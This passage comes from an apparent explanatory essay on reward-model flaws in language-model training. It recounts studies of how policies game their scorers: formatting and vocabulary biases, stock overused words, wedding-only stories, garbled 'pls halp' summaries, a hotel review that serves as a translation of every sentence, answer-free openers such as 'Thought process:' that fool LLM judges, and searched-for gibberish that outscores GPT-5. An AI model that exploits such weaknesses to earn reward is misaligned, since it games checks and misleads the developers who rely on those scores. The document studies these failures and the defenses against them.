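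Reward models can also undervalue refusals. Meta's heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely put a heart on one. Han and colleagues tried filtering the training data with a safety classifier, but this reduced the bias only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. The predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses.

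These findings are consistent with the earlier cases if formulaic caution is distinguished from calibrated doubt. Formulaic caution appears whether or not there is anything to be cautious about, while calibrated doubt varies with how likely the answer is to be correct. For example, a calibrated model that says it is 70% sure should be right about 70% of the time. A refusal to discuss chinchillas does not express doubt about any fact, and a model that refuses such harmless requests can still be overconfident about history.

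A reward model can damage the calibration of hedges by scoring them either too high or too low. Suppose that the reference model hedges in 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, so a hedge is a useful warning, and that training changes only the wording of an answer, with a penalty weight β of 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a hedge by e³, or about 20, if the hedge adds 0.3 to the score, and divides them by about 20 if it subtracts 0.3.

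| Effect of a hedge on the score | Hedges in wrong answers | Hedges in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 60% | 20% |
| −0.3 in every answer | 7% | 1% |
| +0.3 in every answer | 97% | 83% |
| +0.3 if wrong, −0.3 if right | 97% | 1% |

A fixed penalty for hedging nearly eliminates hedges, while a fixed bonus puts them in almost every answer. Both shrink the difference in how often wrong and right answers are hedged from 40 percentage points to 14 or fewer, so readers lose most of the warning that an answer may be wrong. Only a score that depends on whether the answer is right makes hedges more informative.

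Leng and colleagues' two corrections follow this principle. One trains the reward model on examples with explicit confidence statements, so that high confidence raises the score of a good response and lowers the score of a bad one. The other adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning according to whether a response scores above or below the recent average. Both made the policy's stated confidence more accurate while keeping its performance close to ordinary PPO's. But both depend on the reward model to distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the reward model overrates a fluent mistake, it will also reward confidence in that mistake.

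The direction of the bias probably depends on what the comparisons ask people to judge. People looking for harm have reason to choose a refusal or a comforting phrase, while those comparing factual answers may take confidence as a sign of knowledge. This explanation is inferred from separate experiments with different models and tasks. If it is right, the language prior includes both cautious and confident wording, and the comparisons determine which becomes more common. Raters' dislike of hedging would then be a human source of overconfidence, but one that comes from how people judge text rather than how often they hedge when they write.

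## Formatting habits, favourite words and fixed topics

A policy can also raise its score through a response's formatting, vocabulary or subject. Bold type, a particular verb or a happy ending fits many different prompts, so training can spread these features as easily as it spreads a stock apology.

### How much formatting moves the score

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of formatting alone by pairing chatbot responses that contained a pattern, such as bold text, with copies that had only that pattern removed. Each pattern had 200 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models (reward models and other models that compare responses) chose between the two versions. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the formatted version, counting a tie as half a win.

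| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3) | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

Six of the seven models favoured bold text, but their preferences on emoji differed. Skywork-Critic chose the version with emoji 97% of the time and FsfairX 15%. The same starting policy would probably learn to use emoji if trained against Skywork-Critic and to avoid them if trained against FsfairX.

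OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on comparisons meant to remove several biases, but not format biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased judge. That standard is too strict for lists, because instructions can be harder to follow as a paragraph. They also found clearer errors, in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the response with the worse content.

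The RM-Bench benchmark tests for this error. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each original response is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup behind bold text, lists and headings. A language model rewrites it in two plainer styles, one detailed and one short. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, and the incorrect answer has it in the hard pairs. A reward model that relies on length or formatting therefore does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

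### How few comparisons teach a preference

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately planted a preference for formatting. They took a set of 71,600 comparisons, removed those that contained the pattern they were studying, and added a few in which only the preferred response had it.

A reward model trained without added list or bold-text comparisons chose lists 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when list comparisons made up 0.14% of the data, which is at most about 100 comparisons, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. The preference for bold text took slightly more data to shift, rising from 57.5% to 61% with 0.14% and to 88% with 0.7%.

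So few comparisons can have this effect because nothing else in the data offsets them. A feature that is absent from both responses doesn't affect the pairwise loss. In every comparison that contains a list, the response with the list was preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the bonus for lists grows. Ordinary data also includes comparisons in which the response with a list was rejected, which would limit the bonus.

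The 57.5% for bold text is a little surprising, since the comparisons behind it contained no bold text. The reward model started as a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chatbot that already used a lot of bold text and lists, and may have kept a slight preference for bold text from that model.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models. When the starting policy was Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO further increased its use of bold text and lists, even with the reward model whose comparisons contained neither. To compare training methods, they switched to a starting policy that used less formatting. PPO and an iterative version of DPO, which kept drawing new responses from the policy as it changed, produced more formatting than ordinary DPO, which drew all its responses from the starting policy. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had increased formatting about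 as much as ordinary DPO did with 60,000, and later rounds increased it further.

The iterative version also replaced the reference model with the previous round's policy at the start of each round, so the KL constraint did not include drift from earlier rounds.

### Where people agree with the models

People like formatting too, though usually less than GPT-4 does. Zhang and colleagues examined almost 50,000 comparisons judged by people and found that bold text and lists were more common in the winning responses. In other datasets, GPT-4 generally showed a stronger preference for both, and it also favoured emoji and links, which people did not.

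The most recent measurement comes from Compar:IA, a French site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that one standard deviation more bold text went with 19.0% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models involved and for other formatting. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, that means a win rate of about 54%. The odds were 6.6% higher for lists and 3.5% higher for emoji. Without the adjustment for other formatting, the three figures were higher, at 27.0%, 16.8% and 8.8%, because answers with one kind of formatting tend to have others. The answers also differed in content, so some of the remaining association may reflect care in the writing.

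In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how people and preference models judged the same pairs of responses. They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote the result without the feature, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote determined the human preference. The researchers tested four reward models trained on one popular collection of comparisons, as well as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges.

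On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed most about jargon and vagueness (over 50%) and least about lists (about 15%). Models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. People chose the more flattering version about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often, but the three language-model judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

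Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 of the reward models' training comparisons. When only one of the two responses used a list, that response won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. The data favoured jargon only slightly, but the reward models came to favour it far more than the people in the experiment did.

A reward model can get people's average preference for lists right and still produce an artifact. If lists win 65.5% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, the pairwise loss is lowest when a list adds log(65.5/34.5), or 0.64, to the score. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by e^6.4, or about 600, so a policy that started with lists in 8% of its answers would end with them in 98%.

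Raters who chose a list in two comparisons out of three weren't asking for one every time. If they preferred lists for some questions and prose for others, the reward model gives lists too much credit on the questions where prose works better. If the split reflects different tastes among raters, the policy gives everyone the majority's choice. How much the policy exaggerates the preference depends heavily on the penalty. At a β of 1, lists would rise only from 8% to 14%.

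Some of the preferences may come from the styles of other chatbots rather than from people's taste. Fein and colleagues found that reward models respond to the distinctive styles of particular chatbot families, and that the best-performing reward models do so about as much as an older one. Responses from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families are common in the public comparison data, and a reward model may learn to reward styles that appear often in that data. A policy trained against it would then pick up another chatbot's mannerisms.

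### Removing a preference for formatting

Deleting the formatted responses from the training data works poorly. Zhang and colleagues had to discard 57% of their comparisons to remove every response with bold text or lists. This eliminated the reward model's preference for such formatting, but its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

A reward model with two outputs, whose sum predicts which response people chose, worked better. Training makes one output track the amount of formatting and keeps the other independent of it. Developers then use only the independent output as the reward. With this change, responses with bold text scored higher in 50.5% of pairs, down from 89%, and responses with lists in 53%, down from 92.5%. Accuracy on the difficult comparisons was 72.8%, slightly higher than without the correction.

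Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on additional comparisons in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature, such as vagueness, jargon or lists. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The models had already matched people's liking for lists, so further training against lists overcorrected.

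*SteerRM* (2026) looks for formatting inside the reward model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the reward model's internal activity into many features. One feature responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown. The text that activated it most included property listings with the new heating system in bold, so it detects the markup regardless of the subject. Such features appear in the early layers and transfer well between reward models, although the models differ in how much they rely on them.

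### OpenAI's goblins

Favourite words spread much as formatting does. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several successive versions of ChatGPT habitually used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time.

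The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, which instructed the model to be a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

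The instructions explain part of this difference, since a request for playfulness makes odd metaphors more likely. To look for a cause in training, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

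That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in each. Because the same parameters produce both kinds of response, training that makes a word more likely in one condition can make it more likely in the other. The word can still be much more common in one condition after equal proportional increases. For example, if its use tripled, it could go from 3% to 9% of Nerdy responses and from 0.04% to 0.12% of the others.

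OpenAI also describes a loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the responses that earn a high reward contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the responses that the policy produces during training.
4. Developers use some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model is even more likely to write the word.

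When each model learns from the previous model's responses, a habit can grow past the limits of a single training run. Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of responses and each generation of reinforcement learning triples its frequency. The second model starts at 0.3%, and after four generations the word appears in 8.1% of responses. Going from 0.1% to 8.1% in one run would add a penalty of β · log 81, or about 4.4β, to a response containing the word. Each tripling adds only about 1.1β, because the penalty in each run is relative to a reference model that already has the habit.

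OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Telling tics from legitimate uses takes some judgment about context. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for, and recommends comparing it with other writing for a similar purpose and audience.

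OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less frequent in GPT-5.4. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before staff found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives few absolute rates. A rise of 175% could mean from 4 to 11 responses in a million or in a hundred. The 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a trained reward model or from a language model following written criteria. The later rise in GPT-5.5 fits the loop, but the old reward may also have contributed, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects.

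The loop complicates the earlier test of how likely the reference model was to write an artifact before reinforcement learning. A reference model trained on an earlier model's responses may be quite likely to write about goblins, even though the habit came from a reward. The same thing can happen during pretraining. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short overview of how post-training reduces variety, ChatGPT's output is so widespread online that even models without preference training imitate its style.

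### "Delve" and human feedback

After ChatGPT's release, "delve", "intricate" and "realm" suddenly became more common in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models learn such words from human feedback. They gave two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each version continue them. One version was only pretrained, while the other was also trained on instructions and human preferences. Each wrote more than 2 million words.

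The trained version used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words and the pretrained version 4.3 times, an increase of 2,829%. Use of "nuanced" rose by 8,342%, but the pretrained version used it only 0.6 times per million words, or once or twice in its whole output. Some differences had nothing to do with style. Use of "radar" rose by about 2,590% because the trained version stuck more closely to abstracts about radar.

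A KL penalty would do little to prevent increases of this size, as with the farewells from Meta's chatbot. If words were drawn independently, raising "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4 per million would add only about 0.05 nats of KL divergence for a 300-word response.

The comparison cannot show which stage of training caused the change, because the two versions differ in both instruction training and preference training. Juzek and Ward consider human preferences the most plausible source because nobody has linked instruction training to word overuse. Llama's preference training also involved DPO, so even a change in vocabulary caused by that stage need not come from reinforcement learning.

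To test the preference, Juzek and Ward had the trained version write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords. They selected 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless participants. People chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

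Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but that analysis treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and pairs, but it compares the average with zero when it should compare it with 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 55%, so the experiment is also consistent with no preference.

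If this small preference is real, it could still matter. A split of 52.4% to 47.6% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.10. The optimal policy would multiply the odds of the wordier abstract by 2.6 with a β of 0.1, and by about 15,000 with a β of 0.01.

Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing "delve" or 20 other notorious words from the experiment, because many people now recognize "delve" as a sign of AI writing. When the abstract with more suspect words in a pair included "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Raters may be marking down words they have learned to spot, but Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only afterwards and call for more data.

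Raters may like the overused words for several reasons. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of these words were already becoming more common before language models. The words may also be more familiar in the raters' own varieties of English, although follow-up work has not confirmed this. Or raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. In that case the preference would come from the rating task, and raters might not use the words in their own writing.

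*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines a whole sentence pattern, the "not X but Y" construction, in which a writer raises one description only to replace it with another. It names web copywriting and human feedback as sources, with feedback probably the decisive one. The paper acknowledges that it infers this from research on single words, since it did not compare models before and after training on feedback. Another suggested explanation does not involve reward. A person can delete a first attempt before anyone reads it, but a language model writes one token at a time and can only correct itself in text the reader sees.

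### Every story ends at a wedding

Some policies return to the same subject whatever the prompt. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about machine learning, retells a case from OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team accidentally overoptimized a policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. The policy continued every story it was given until the characters were at a wedding party.

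The policy usually brought the story to a wedding through a plausible turn of events. In at least one case, though, it ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

Christiano attributes the weddings to a reward model that predicted sentiment poorly and was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Suppose it gives a 99% probability that a wedding scene is positive and 90% that a promotion is. If the score is the log-odds, the wedding scores 4.6 and the promotion 2.2, although readers may find both equally cheerful. If one continuation in 1,000 would normally reach a wedding, weddings take over when the score gap of 2.4, divided by β, exceeds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. This happens once β falls below about 0.35.

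The score also depended only on the sentiment of the continuation, not on how well it suited the story, so the best ending was the same for every prompt. With a reward model that scored whether a response answered the request, the best response would differ from one request to another.

Dharna and colleagues suggest a slightly different cause, which is that the people who labelled the training data consistently rated wedding stories as highly positive. In their explanation the reward model learned a human taste, whereas in Christiano's it was only more confident that weddings were positive than that other happy events were. Deciding between the two would require the labels or the reward model's scores for other events.

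No such data are public. The story first appeared in a 2022 blog post, and neither the post nor *AI Finds A Way* reports how often weddings occurred, how high they scored or how far the policy had moved from its reference model. The prompts also came only from a fiction dataset. The story is still an anecdote, though Christiano's involvement makes it more credible than hearsay.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) trained a policy on a similar task, continuing passages of fiction in a positive tone. One passage mentions a local politician called Paul Gibson. Before training, one of the three sample continuations described his violent election campaign. After training, all three praised him as a good, nice or intelligent man. These few samples show a narrower range of content but no single fixed topic.

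Researchers call such a loss of variety mode collapse. The 2022 blog post on the wedding parties also described text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, which gave nearly the same answer to certain prompts every time. Its author at first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then learned that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that people had rated highly. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF. Some of the RLHF models gave more varied output than their base models.

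A fixed topic or style is thus weak evidence of reinforcement learning. It may still be evidence of selection by human ratings, because fine-tuning only on top-rated samples also discards whatever raters like less. Suppose half of a model's poems rhyme, and raters give top marks to 30% of the rhyming poems and 10% of the others. Three quarters of the poems kept for fine-tuning will then rhyme. *Generative AI mode collapse* reports that real chatbots steer even unrhymed poems toward rhyme.

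Neither method rewards variety, since raters and reward models usually judge one response at a time. The hundredth story about a wedding party scores as well as the first, and the repetition is visible only across many outputs. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) compared stories by people and by GPT models about love between humans and artificial beings. The GPT-3.5 stories hardly differed from one another, and the GPT stories in general tended to end with a moral lesson. The comparison used finished chatbots, so it cannot separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

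## Degenerate text that scores highly

Reward models give high scores to some text so bad that no reader would accept it. Researchers have found such text both by accident, during ordinary training, and by searching for it. Finding it during training shows that the reward model overrates it and that the policy can produce it. A search can show that the reward model overrates a text, but not that a policy would write it.

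### Summaries ending in "pls halp"

The best-documented accident comes from the 2020 experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, in which Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained policies with a range of KL penalties against an early version of their reward model, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell, and eventually the two became anti-correlated.

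The published samples come from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting point. Nearly all of them follow one template, in which somebody stubbornly does something, often "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and this is "negatively effecting" some part of life. The rest of the summary contains swearing about the situation and a request for help, often with "pls halp".

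| Subject of the post | Opening of the summary | Claimed harm |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord who has not repaired a fridge | "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" | "lease both financially and relationally" |
| A roommate who takes extra rent | "roommate stubbornly keeps pocketing roommate rent" | "stability of cohabitation both financially and relationally" |
| Finding work after a layoff | "kid stubbornly postponees pursuing job" | "forward employment mobility both personally and financially" |
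| Learning gymnastics | "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" | "long term fitness progress both personally and academically" |

Stiennon and colleagues say that the summaries are long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies but "do still reflect the rough gist of the post". The summaries do keep to the subject, but their details are less accurate than this suggests. The policy gives medical reasons for the laid-off person's delay in finding work, while the human-written summary mentions only debt and a lack of motivation.

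The gist probably survived because the reward model rewarded it. In tests on later versions, the reward models scored a post's own title above a random title at least 97% of the time, so a policy that ignored the post would have scored much lower. On posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added about 66% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only about 25% of the time, but it scored a title written twice above the same title written once about 42% of the time. A higher score for asking for advice would explain "pls halp", although nobody ran these tests on the version used to produce the samples.

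The 250 nats also indicate how likely the starting model was to write such summaries. A response's average surprisal under the reference model equals the KL divergence plus the policy's own entropy, so it is at least 250 nats here, which corresponds to a probability below 1 in 10^108. Ordinary summaries are improbable too, because there are so many ways to word one. At 2 nats per token, for example, a 40-token summary would have a surprisal of 80 nats. The overoptimized summaries are far less likely than that. Best-of-n sampling, which was also used in the experiment with n up to 2,048, had practically no chance of finding them.

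### One translation for every sentence

A translation experiment produced text unrelated to its source. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models against several automatic metrics in turn. One of these, BLEURT, is a neural network that compares a translation with a human reference translation and predicts how people would rate it. The team first trained each model by imitation, then generated 12 candidate translations of every sentence and made the higher-scoring candidates more probable.

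When the team trained an English-to-German translator against BLEURT, the translator's BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the reference, fell by 100%. The translator gave 689 of the 3,003 different test sentences the same German translation, and another 386 a version that differed by one capital letter. The German text is a clumsy hotel review praising the location and staff, and it includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful".

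Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation because BLEURT gives it a high score whatever the reference is. The translation scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against a sentence about sunshine. To measure the loss of variety, they calculated the entropy of the outputs. If all 3,003 translations are different, the entropy is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55 bits, and the human translations reached this value. The output of the translator trained on BLEURT had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the same as about 96 equally common sentences.

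The training corpus contained many similar hotel reviews, with lines such as "The room was clean and comfortable." Yan and colleagues think this made such sentences easy for the translator to produce. BLEURT's training data also came partly from translation corpora, and they suggest this is why it scores the reviews highly. They did not test the explanation by retraining without the reviews. If their explanation is right, the hotel-review content came from human writing, but its high scores against unrelated references came from BLEURT's errors.

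Another metric, BARTScore, led a German-to-English translator to write "Mallorca!" over and over for hundreds of test sentences. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model would generate one text from another, and language models easily predict repetition. Yan and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the metric's basic design.

The collapse under BLEURT occurred in translation from English into German and Chinese, while translation into English remained stable. The training had no KL penalty to keep the translator close to its starting point. The collapse disappeared when the team gave ordinary imitation 40% or 60% of the weight in the training objective.

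Adding a second metric to BLEURT also prevented the collapse, and the outputs became as varied as the human translations. BERTScore was one metric that worked. It matches the words of the translation to those of the reference, so it is unlikely to give a high score to a hotel review as a translation of the news. The reward-model ensembles discussed earlier, whose members were trained on the same comparisons, gave less protection.

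### Openers in place of answers

A policy can also earn a high score by introducing an answer and then stopping without giving it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, as a judge to compare the policy's response to each question with a correct reference answer. The policy earned a reward of 1 if the judge decided that the two agreed, and 0 otherwise.

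During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had begun to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," and the judge kept accepting them as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, including opening phrases in several languages, punctuation marks and a blank space. The table shows how often five general-purpose models accepted four of these responses on a benchmark that covers many subjects.

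| Judge | Blank space | ":" | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 49.2% | 67.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 4.7% | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude 4 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.1% |

These rates explain why the policy stopped trying to answer. If it can solve 40% of its questions, trying to answer earns an average reward of about 0.4, while the last opener in the table earns about 0.7 from the Qwen judge. The policy can also find this opener easily, since many models begin their answers that way. Training only has to make the policy stop there, which the starting model would rarely do.

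The paper says the problem also affects leading proprietary models. This is true of GPT-4o, but o1 and Claude 4 accepted the ten responses less than 1% of the time on average in this benchmark. On another benchmark, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. Larger judges were not always better. The 7-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family accepted the empty responses 9.0% of the time on average, compared with 51.4% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

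Removing the question from the judge's instructions greatly reduced the problem. This may be because a judge shown both the question and the correct answer sometimes checks whether those two agree and overlooks the response. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help.

Training the judge to reject openers did help. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled it incorrect, and added these to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the test openers on any benchmark, although the added examples did not include those phrases. The 7-billion-parameter version still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses. Such adversarial training is simple to set up because an opener by itself is never a correct answer.

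### Every possible one-token answer

In these three cases, training led the policy to whatever the scorer happened to overrate. A search can test more responses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) made the search exhaustive by limiting responses to a single token. Ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including words, parts of words, fragments of code and emoji.

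The highest-scoring tokens were mostly sensible answers. A 2-billion-parameter model gave high scores to "LOVE", "wonder", "felicity" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer gave high scores to "freedom", "LIFE" and "opportunity". Its top ten also included ".life", which looks more like part of a web address or a program than an answer.

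The two models differed more in what they scored lowest. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it was mainly slurs and words for violence, while for the 3-billion-parameter model, it was mainly scraps of program code such as ".assertFalse". Both models also scored ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data.

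Most tokens received low scores and only a few scored much higher, so a stray fragment usually scored poorly. For most of the models, common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that this preference comes from pretraining. It would generally lower the reward a policy gets for strange text. But some tokens, among them "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well as answers to both the question about the best thing ever and the one about the worst, which makes them a milder case of the universal translation.

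Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. The reward models ranked more than 7,000 of these topics as candidates for the greatest thing ever. The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs if ties are ignored. Between a reward model and the website's visitors, it was 0.29, or agreement on just under 65% of pairs.

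Five reward models gave "Unconditional love" the highest score, but one gave it to "Sports bra" and another to the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Policies trained hard enough against these models could therefore converge on quite different answers to the same question. The visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well, so their choices are an imperfect measure of human taste.

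Checking every longer response would be impossible, so Christian and colleagues used the 2-billion-parameter model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The response "** LIFE.", which includes the asterisks for bold text, scored 9.4 on the original question, while "LOVE" alone scored 4.6. When the question about the best thing ever no longer asked for one word, the highest-scoring response they found began "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.**" and ended "Cheers friend!" A high-scoring answer about the worst thing ever included "This famous response WINS!"

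These strings are ungrammatical but partly readable. They combine bold type, praise and a friendly farewell, all of which other reward models also overrate. The study did not compare their scores with those of good full-length answers, so a sensible paragraph might have scored higher. The search also used the reward model's gradients, whereas reinforcement learning usually uses only the scores.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

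*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a reward model can prefer nonsense to a good answer. The researchers deliberately searched for high-scoring text outside natural language. A language model wrote responses, and a fixed mapping replaced its tokens with others, which turned the text into nonsense. The reward model scored only the nonsense, and reinforcement learning used those scores to train the language model. The researchers tried two mappings. One decoded the model's token numbers using another model's vocabulary, and the other shuffled the vocabulary at random.

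Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They tested it with eight responses to each of 100 prompts and used GPT-5's answers to the same prompts for comparison.

| Responses | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained gibberish, other vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% |
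| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

The winning responses mix pieces of several languages with repeated bits of code. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The gibberish contained no story but scored +43.75, while GPT-5's answer scored +30.63. A second reward model, built on a different language model, gave similar results. The two kinds of gibberish averaged +16.86 and +14.81, compared with +8.12 for GPT-5, and outscored GPT-5's answers 97.9% and 92.9% of the time.

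Both reward models scored random tokens far below GPT-5's answers, so text doesn't score highly just because it is unfamiliar. High scores come from particular patterns that optimization has to find. Before training, responses that had passed through the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15, and only about 1% scored higher than GPT-5's answers.

The study shows that such strings exist, but it doesn't show that normal training finds them. The researchers had turned off the KL penalty, which would have been extremely large for strings of this length. Gao and colleagues also did most of their runs without a KL penalty, so the mapping is more unusual than the missing penalty. It made the search start with nonsense, whereas an ordinary policy starts with readable answers.

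An ordinary policy would probably have to produce lower-scoring text before it reached this gibberish. The scores of shortened responses support this. Zhang and colleagues truncated the gibberish made with the other vocabulary at multiples of 256 tokens and scored each version. The shortest versions scored below zero on average, and the average was still only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, but it rose to more than +30 at the full 2,048.

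The jump likely occurs because training scored only complete responses, so the beginning of a response did not have to score well on its own. An ordinary policy might never get past the low-scoring early stages, but the study did not train one without the mapping to test this.

### Scores for each step of reasoning

Reward models for mathematics often score every step of a solution, and these are called process reward models. Scoring each step should make it harder to earn a reward with an empty or badly reasoned answer. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack*, using both ordinary training and a deliberate search.

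The training experiments used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The policy's only reward came from a process reward model, which was a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model in one run and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the other.

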